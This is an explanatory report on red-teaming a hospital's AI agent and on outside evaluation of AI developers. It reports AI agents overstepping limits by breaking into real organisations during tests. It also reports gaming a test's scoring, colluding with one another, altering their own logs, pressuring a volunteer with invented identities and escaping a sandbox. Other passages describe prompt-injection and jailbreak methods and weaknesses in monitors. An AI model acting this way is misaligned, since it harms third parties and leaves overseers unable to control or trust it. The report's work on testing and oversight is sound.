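Ordinary conversations rarely include a determined attack, so a hospital that wants to know how its AI agent would handle one has to arrange it. Suppose the discharge-note tool has become an agent that reads letters from outside the hospital, looks up patients' records and sends notes to family doctors. Before launch, the hospital hires an external red team to attack it.

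### The harm, the attacker and the version

"Try to break the agent" is too vague to grade, so the hospital names a harm and an attacker: someone who can send the hospital a letter, but has no account and no inside help, gets the agent to reveal another patient's record. The hospital may still show the team the agent's hidden instructions to save time, but the report should include this, because the real attacker would not have them.

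How often a prompt injection succeeds depends heavily on the attacker's route. In a direct injection, the attacker types manipulative instructions into the chat. In an indirect one, the attacker hides them in something the agent will read, such as a letter or a web page. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at the company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports on a public competition in which direct attacks succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time on average and indirect ones 27.1 per cent. A red team that only chatted with the hospital's agent could therefore make it look much safer than it is.

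The team must also know which version it is attacking and which safeguards are on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products with the same weights: Claude Mythos 5, which is available to selected partners, and Claude Fable 5, which is available to everyone and has extra filters. In one hacking test, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, so a red team should also check what the model does before a filter flags the attempt. As in the earlier ten-day audit, the team should test with the safeguards on and off.

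A set-up that suits a comparison of models may not suit a customer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition with 13 models, in which step-by-step thinking was switched off in most of the models that offer it, to make the comparison fair to those that don't. If the hospital's agent uses step-by-step thinking, the red team should leave it on.

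### Experts, crowds and automated attackers

A large crowd can find many failures in a few weeks. In the Gray Swan competition, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models and used simulated tools in 44 invented scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes. They did not know which model they were attacking, but they saw the agent's responses immediately and could refine their attacks.

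The organisers then picked 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. A single attempt caused a failure in 20 to 60 per cent of the scenarios, depending on the model, and within 10 to 100 attempts most agents failed in nearly all of them. Attacks collected from a crowd can therefore be used to test later models. But participants pursue whatever earns prizes, which here rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first. OpenAI's o3 model was also added late, which may have inflated its failure rate. The later competition shuffled the models' names for each participant, so that the first model on the list would not attract most of the attacks.

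Experts can judge whether an answer would help a criminal, and can change their approach when an attempt fails. They also use automation. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's red team asking a model for a dangerous recipe. When the model refused, the team used its own algorithm to send thousands of prompts until one worked.

The nonprofit FAR.AI compared random and expert-guided attacks in a search for universal jailbreaks, which are ways past a model's safeguards that work on many harmful requests. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the nonprofit tried 1,000 random combinations of publicly documented techniques and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models. On Grok 4.5, the random attacks yielded 63 universal jailbreaks and the guided ones 385. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the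 figures were 18 and 231. Per attack, expert guidance was about 12 times as productive on Grok and 26 times on Gemini. Neither method found any universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Automated methods can do more than FAR.AI's attacks, which combined known techniques. In February 2026, AISI announced one that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

| Attackers | Tend to find | Tend to miss |
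|---|---|---|
| Experts | Serious failures that take several steps or specialist knowledge | Rare failures, and tricks outside their experience |
| A crowd | Many different tricks, and weaknesses that models share | Specialised harms, and anything that earns no prize |
| Automated attackers | Rare failures, variants of known attacks, and old faults that return after an update | Harms that the scoring program can't recognise |

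The hospital could start with automated attacks, which are cheap, then give the results to a small team of security specialists and a pharmacist. A public competition makes more sense for the company that sells the agent to many hospitals.

### Time and budget

AISI measures how long its experts need to defeat a system's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. The table adds later results reported by The Decoder and SC Media.

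| System and type of request | Expert time |
|---|---|
| A leading system, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Another leading system, released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026, malicious hacking requests | 6 hours |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026, single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws | A few hours |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026, malicious tasks with several tool calls | About 2 days |

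These figures do not form a trend. AISI warned that the Fable 5 results came from a compressed test with newly adapted methods, and that they do not measure how robust the model's safeguards are compared with those of other models. AISI's experts also did not get the model to complete a long malicious task.

The time it takes to get past a single model's safeguards varies with the request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of AISI's red team says that some requests take hours and others about 10 minutes, because companies concentrate their defences on a few subjects. They may not have put much effort into protecting discharge notes.

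A one-day exercise could easily end before the first successful attack. The hospital should budget in expert hours, allow well over the published times for the most difficult attacks, and keep perhaps a fifth of the budget for retesting. It should also decide whether the team stops at its first success or keeps looking for other kinds of failure. Stopping early saves money but may leave easier attacks undiscovered.

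### Rules for dangerous findings

A successful attack can be dangerous if it leaks, even if the test harms nobody. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on other models too, especially those from the same developer. A leaked attack on the hospital's agent could therefore be used against agents at other hospitals.

The contract should authorise the attacks before testing starts, since uninvited testers can face account bans or legal action. It should also specify who must be told of a serious finding, how quickly, and where the team stores it. For example, a tester who extracts one hospital record should stop there, tell the hospital and the developer the same day, and store the method in a file that only named people can open. The contract should also let the team warn other developers whose models share the weakness, because a duty of secrecy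 to one company could otherwise leave the others' customers at risk.

### Keeping the test contained

A test can also reach real systems by mistake. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking-test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. An outside partner, Irregular, had supplied the test environment, in which the models had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a practice network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

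In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company, took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the system was real but carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code repository, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

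The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had usually checked only a sample of records after its tests. A reviewer who reads a random 1 per cent of the runs has about a 6 per cent chance of seeing any of the six runs with incidents (1 − 0.99⁶).

AISI found a similar problem in its own tests on 28 July. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented several identities to pressure a software volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, partly so that the agents could download tools, and nobody was monitoring the runs live.

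Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says that it has since resumed outside tests of unreleased models, and asks every partner that runs them with reduced safeguards to follow these rules:

- Run the test in a sealed environment, by default without internet access, and check the seal before each evaluation.
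- Have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision.
- Make sure the task has a solution, because an agent that cannot reach its target may look for another one.
- State the permitted targets and actions as instructions. "Do not use the internet" remains valid if someone leaves a connection open, whereas "you have no internet access" becomes false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

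In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. A month later, it also blamed the models for acting recklessly and explaining away evidence that their targets were real. The later account is more convincing, because better isolation would not make Opus 4.7 stop after recognising a real company.

Isolation can also fail. In a later outside test, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sealed environment to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. A sealed environment is also less realistic, and a model may more easily recognise that it is being tested. For the hospital, the added safety outweighs the loss of realism. The team can attack a copy of the agent that holds records of invented patients, sends its notes to a test mailbox and has no connection to the pharmacy.

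### Recording and grading attempts

The team should log every attempt, including failures, with the date, tester, version, settings and full response. The log must also show which model answered. When Fable 5's filters flag a request, an older model usually answers instead, so a tester may jailbreak the wrong model. In a dispute reported by SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined a researcher's claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 and concluded that some outputs came from a different model and the rest contained only general, publicly available information. A log showing which model gave each answer would have settled the first point. To settle the second, both sides needed to agree beforehand how useful an answer had to be to count as a success.

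The report must also define what counts as an attempt. In the Gray Swan competition, about 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded, but the published average success rate was 12.7 per cent because the organisers divided by user sessions rather than attempts.

AI judges graded the competition entries first, and participants could appeal to AISI's experts. Appeals would correct grades that were too strict, but participants had no reason to appeal a success they didn't deserve. The organisers used a stricter AI judge to select attacks for their later test. The hospital's experts should check a random sample of both passes and failures.

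A draft scale from Anthropic grades jailbreaks for hacking from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak scores 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. The hospital can similarly rank a simple letter that exposes any patient's record above an elaborate one that exposes a single appointment date.

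### What a failure rate can tell the hospital

Suppose the team sends 1,000 attack letters and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has a probability p of success, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 attempts, the limit is about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, ten million similar uses would produce about 30,000 failures. Most letters are not attacks, so the hospital should expect fewer failures from ordinary use, but zero failures in the test does not mean the failure rate is zero.

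The same reasoning applies to costs. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and more than $14,200 on the two models where its search failed. But a search that fails after $14,200 shows only that the average cost is above about a third of that, or $4,700, at 95 per cent confidence, which is still about 80 times the cost for Grok 4.5.

Low failure rates also give little protection against attackers who keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), a summary of the International AI Safety Report, says that attackers given ten attempts at prompt injection succeed about 50 per cent of the time. If those attempts were independent, each would succeed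 less than 7 per cent of the time.

Real attempts are seldom independent, because attackers learn from each response. Their chances may rise with each attempt, and they can reuse or share an attack that works, so the 63 per cent figure could be far too low. It could also be too high for an attacker who tries the same poor idea 200 times.

A test with no failures is also less reassuring when its results are not independent. Suppose five testers each send 200 letters, and results from the same tester have a correlation of 0.1 because the letters are similar. By the survey-sampling formula used earlier for AI checkers, the 1,000 letters count as only about 48 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3 to about 6 per cent. Even automated runs can influence one another. In AISI's July incident, one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and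 used.

The hospital should therefore ask how many different strategies the team tried and how many hours it spent, as well as how many letters it sent. It should also let testers adapt to the agent's responses, because a fixed set of attacks is a poor substitute for that. In June 2026, AISI's experts got past Fable 5's safeguards on single hacking requests within hours. In July, FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on the model and found no universal jailbreak. However, the safeguards may have changed in between, and the two groups counted different things as success.

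### Reporting and retesting

The red team writes one report for the hospital and the developer, with enough detail to reproduce each failure, and another for other readers that leaves out the attack methods. Both reports should state which attacker the team imitated, which version of the system it tested, how many hours it spent and what it did not try.

After the developer makes its fixes, the outside team should repeat the successful attacks, try to defeat the fixes with new ones, and check that the agent still handles harmless letters. If the team repeated only the old attacks, the developer could pass by blocking those exact letters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes retests with both old and new attacks for GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI's own automated attackers carried out the rounds of new attacks it mentions.

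A retest should use the version that customers will get. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's six-hour jailbreak, but a configuration problem stopped AISI from verifying the final set-up. The hospital's contract should reserve days for the retest, and the hospital should delay the launch if the team can't get the right version. Switching to a more capable model is no substitute for a fix, because AISI found almost no relationship between models' general ability and their resistance to attacks from the competition.

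### The charge that red teaming is for show

Critics complain that "red teaming" can mean almost anything, from an afternoon with two friendly consultants to a month of attacks by thousands of people, and that a company can advertise either as proof of care. Technical terms vary too. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one subject. AISI uses the term for jailbreaks that extract answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Anthropic's system card describes its hacking safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break, which doesn't tell readers that AISI had partly broken them within hours.

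Customers can also mistake taking part in a test for passing it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the developer, Reflection, was co-sponsoring and taking part in a three-week contest that offered prizes for attacks on working agents. Taking part is worthwhile, but customers cannot tell from it how well the model resisted the attacks.

Defenders can reply that the looseness of the term is a reason to plan better rather than test less. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard that lists attacks a leading model should withstand, and severity scales may make results easier to compare. There is also some evidence that red teaming improves products. AISI links the rise from 10 minutes to over 7 hours to extra layers of protection and companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks. That comparison covers only two systems, and AISI found much less progress outside biological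 misuse.

The critics are right about exercises whose results could not change any decision. Before the red teaming begins, the hospital should write down which results would delay the launch. If its managers cannot name any, they should not pay for the exercise.

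## Reviewing, investigating and evaluating from inside the developer

A hospital can arrange attacks on its own AI agent, but outsiders usually need a developer's invitation to read its incident records or question its engineers. METR, the nonprofit whose staff tested GPT-4 before its release, has accepted several such invitations since 2025. Its staff have reviewed a developer's own safety arguments, investigated a serious incident and, since October 2026, worked inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees. How much the public learned each time depended heavily on the terms METR had agreed to.

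### Reviewing a developer's own risk report

A risk report is a developer's written argument about how dangerous its models are. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. The fear is that AI that can do research without people could speed up dangerous work, including work on still more powerful AI, before anyone learns to control the results.

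METR reviewed the report and unpublished material from Anthropic, and released its review in May. It agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions, and added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. If 15 randomly chosen employees all said that the model could not replace a researcher, as many as 18 per cent of their colleagues could still disagree, by the formula used earlier for failed attacks.

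Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a small survey because a single answer could be the only warning. More broadly, METR criticized the argument for leaving out what might happen before full automation. A model that still needs human researchers could make them much faster, and that alone would bring some of the same dangers closer.

If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, namely METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field. The tests are the better evidence, since a company could automate research internally without announcing it. METR was still right to criticise the argument, because a developer can reuse a weak argument for its next model, when the conclusion may no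 longer be true.

METR published two versions of its review. The original covers the report as METR received it, while *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR kept its verdict and its complaints about the survey and the overall argument. A developer can correct a miscounted answer by editing the text, but enlarging a small survey requires more respondents. METR recommends the original review to readers. If reviewers published only their opinion of a corrected text, outsiders would not learn what the developer first got wrong.

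The margin was much thinner in Anthropic's next report, in August. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR had read both the public report and a private version. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

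Nobody could have made that comparison from the public report, and METR could make it only because Anthropic provided both versions. A reviewer who works from documents supplied by the developer can catch a misleading summary or a bad inference, but is much less likely to catch a false record.

### One assessment of four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, starts from METR's questions instead of a developer's argument. This pilot examined the risk that AI agents working inside a developer might deliberately cause harm there. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether they would get the chance).

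METR first wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's posts, collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no control over the report's editing. This arrangement is sensible because it lets a company protect its secrets without letting it soften METR's judgements, although a company could still weaken a judgement by withholding the evidence for it. METR therefore stated at the top of the public report that, apart from redactions noted in the text, none of the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions.

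Asking four rivals about the same danger in the same month also makes it harder for any of them to choose a flattering subject. However, the findings cover only 16 February to 16 March, so they are of limited use for judging later models.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

Investigating an incident involves narrower questions than reviewing a risk report, and the evidence may be scattered through records not designed for outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI then let three people investigate on its premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research. They published their findings on 26 August.

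Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions they agreed with OpenAI:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
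6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

METR had published close equivalents of the first six in a proposal for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the last one, which was a fair addition because the test's design explains much of what happened.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site, though OpenAI had planned for two. They first visited from 29 to 31 July. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear up how it had assembled the data, and on 15 and 16 August to study a fuller set. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent. OpenAI said it had found these by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a search suits a study of the break-in but misses agents that talked to the attackers without joining them. For the last visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of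 them duplicates, from a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board, bringing the total to about 1,300.

The investigators then tested whether the set was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this sample, they estimated that they had slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, and that the agents in their set had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Any investigator who depends on a company for data should run this kind of check, because it doesn't rely on the company's word that nothing is missing.

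The extra days also let the investigators correct mistakes. They had thought a recurring name in the messages referred to a phase of some joint project. On their last visit, they learned that it referred to an agent, usually one that was organising much of the work.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. An oversight in the test made many agents' tasks impossible to complete as instructed. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the test scored their work, so that they could cheat. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds and took part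 anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

### When an AI model reads the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens (words or parts of words). Even if each were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators instead had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search the transcripts and messages and write reports, then checked what they could by hand. They used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

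The AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and buried the important findings. They made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made the agents' deceptions look more innocent or their teamwork more impressive. Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

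Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts is a more serious weakness, because the model had taken part in the attack and so was reporting on the misconduct of its own copies. The investigators saw no sign that it lied but are not confident that they would have noticed. Ghanem and Al-Bander's warning about checkers that share a model with the system they check applies especially strongly here. The investigators could have run a model with public weights on OpenAI's own computers to get a second opinion on a sample, without sending transcripts to a rival company. That model would probably have been a weaker reader, but it would have made different mistakes from GPT-5.6 Sol's.

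The transcripts were not wholly reliable either. In about 7 per cent of them, agents had altered the record of some of their own actions. The cases the investigators found were all small and obvious experiments, but they cannot rule out subtler ones. In October, METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as they protect critical security systems. Investigators also need this protection, since their findings depend on accurate logs.

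### What OpenAI kept out of the investigation

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. The agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, and OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May, but the investigation covered neither. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own inquiry and planned repairs, so the investigation does not show whether OpenAI responded well.

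OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also cut some details of how it had trained and used the main model. According to Wijk and colleagues, it removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions.

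Critics of such arrangements object that the company picks its own examiners, a concern that experts raised about both OpenAI and Anthropic in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Examiners who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. The investigators acknowledge in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the emphasis and tone of some passages after comments from OpenAI.

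The investigators say they stand by their substantive conclusions despite these pressures. They took no payment and were candid about their own motives and errors. OpenAI answered questions freely, made nine researchers available, and twice extended the investigation when the evidence proved incomplete, which a company trying to hide its agents' behaviour would be unlikely to do. All this supports the conclusions they reached, but it does not make up for the limits on what they could investigate. For example, one OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many followed requests from other agents, but looking into that was out of scope.

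METR's proposal of 28 July describes a fuller inquiry. Besides reconstructing the incident, outsiders would find out:

- whether the behaviour belongs to a wider pattern of similar incidents;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how the developer could correct it.

Each of these would require more than transcripts from one week. Investigators would need to run the main model themselves to learn what the agents might have done in other circumstances, but OpenAI said this model was unavailable even to its own researchers. A developer that wants a credible investigation should therefore preserve a working copy of any model involved in a serious incident, along with its training records. It should do this before choosing investigators, because the evidence may be gone if it waits until then.

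### Anthropic's tiers and the METR team

Reviewers and investigators arrive after the developer has written its report or discovered a problem, while embedded evaluators can watch decisions as people make them. According to ITPro, Anthropic said in September that this access would let outsiders follow a model through training, talk directly to employees, check whether the company kept its safety commitments and look for blind spots.

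On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Evaluators are to see the safety information that the company will not publish, and to share their evidence and reasoning about the risks. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and should not own shares in the company or depend on it.

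CNA describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report and may get more access afterwards. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may require redactions, but evaluators can dispute them in public. Evaluators in the third tier also get access close to an employee's, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

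METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues. The laptops may reduce the risk of a leak, since evaluators can read sensitive files without copying them to METR's systems. Attackers probed METR's public systems earlier in 2026 and stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

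Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

One CNA report said these kinds of information "will remain off limits" to METR, while another described them as grounds for redaction. The difference is important because an evaluator who has read a document but cannot quote it can still warn readers that a conclusion depends on it. If METR cannot see the document, it may not know that a warning is needed. Legal privilege matters most here, because a company can route an embarrassing internal inquiry through its lawyers. An embedding contract should list what evaluators cannot read separately from what they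 cannot publish, and should let them record every refusal.

These terms followed a dispute in which, Reuters reported, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks, according to one person familiar with them. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. Private interviews are worth insisting on because employees may say less when a manager is listening.

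In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR also proposes that evaluators with deep access study a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. They would examine whether internal agents could cause serious harm without anyone catching them, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI development.

### Accenture and OpenAI

Anthropic's planned arrangement with Accenture is larger but less developed so far. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is to test models by red teaming, assess whether they behave as intended, and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, The Straits Times reported, with Anthropic funding Accenture's work directly for now. The deal is not exclusive, and Accenture expects to do similar work for other developers.

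In September, Anthropic said that embedded specialists would have access comparable to an employee's. A month later, it said its partnerships with organizations other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. A customer who reads that a consultancy has "embedded evaluators" at a developer should therefore ask what those evaluators can see and whether they can publish without permission.

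OpenAI has promised a similar scheme, but its outside evaluators have so far worked on shorter projects. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour, and had found several previously unknown weaknesses. A single METR employee had also found several in a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March. These small projects are some of the clearest evidence that access to internal systems is useful, since ordinary customers cannot test a monitoring system that only watches a company's own agents.

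### Eleven weeks of data, mostly redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, contains the most detailed findings from deep access so far. The work began before the embedding scheme, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described it as separate from the scheme in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It is still a good test of what the public learns when evaluators see a great deal but can publish much less.

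According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times.

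One basis for this was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

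An estimate of 1.1 would mean that hardly anything had changed, while 2.9 would mean that progress had almost tripled. A reader would want the other evidence to decide between them, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* noted disagreements within METR's team. The redacted material therefore probably does not contain decisive proof, but outsiders cannot judge whether METR weighed it well.

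McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to move faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying. The safety argument is reasonable, but it would justify removing almost any explanation of why a company is ahead, and the company making it also profits from the secrecy. A fair redaction rule requires an independent referee, and METR's terms did not provide for one.

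The terms were also looser than those Anthropic announced for its embedded team, as the table shows.

| Work | Outsiders | Developer's control over the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | METR, at four developers | Approved the release of non-public evidence, without editorial control |
| Hugging Face investigation | Three people for six days | Could remove any non-public information |
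| Acceleration assessment | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | Could remove any non-public information |
| Anthropic's first tier | SecureBio | Must approve publication |
| Anthropic's third tier | Six METR staff | Can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR may dispute publicly |

If Anthropic applies the third-tier categories strictly, it could not remove a figure merely because a competitor would find it useful. METR's first report under those terms will show whether Anthropic interprets "model architecture" narrowly or uses it to cover most of what makes one developer faster than another.

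### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its scheme to the way regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison holds in one respect. Someone based inside an organisation learns how it normally works, and so is more likely to notice changes than a visitor, who sees what the organisation has prepared.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison with bank examiners is unfavorable to Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and procedures refined over decades. Six people with employee-level access also receive as many documents as an employee does, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. He still prefers the scheme to nothing, but calls it a pilot. John Strand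 of Black Hills Information Security, also quoted in the article, welcomes it as the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

Krell is right about coverage. Past work by small teams suggests that six people can find serious faults, since one or two testers found weaknesses in both companies' monitoring systems within three weeks. But it doesn't suggest that six people could show that a whole company has none. METR could help readers by publishing a list of the teams, systems and decisions it did not examine. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR has already said it will describe the scope and limits of its work.

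The main difference between bank examiners and METR's evaluators is legal, and more staff would not remove it. A bank cannot turn its examiners away, and the agency that employs them can order the bank to change its practices. Anthropic chose METR, wrote the tiers, and gave access as a voluntary commitment. METR can publish a criticism but cannot compel anyone to act on it. Rotating evaluators is also harder, because few organisations have the necessary skills. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few bodies.

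METR has an advantage over bank examiners, who generally keep their findings confidential, leaving depositors to rely on the regulator to act. METR can tell the hospitals that use Claude what it found, which gives them a chance to act for themselves. They can use only the findings that are not redacted, so a hospital should read the report's statement of access and redactions before the findings.

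## Testing without the developer's invitation

METR could question Anthropic's staff and read the company's internal files because Anthropic allowed it to. As *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out, independent evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a few companies. Academics, journalists and hobbyists can test a released model without that goodwill. They open an ordinary account or download public model weights, and choose their own questions. But no agreement protects them if the developer objects.

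### What uninvited testers find

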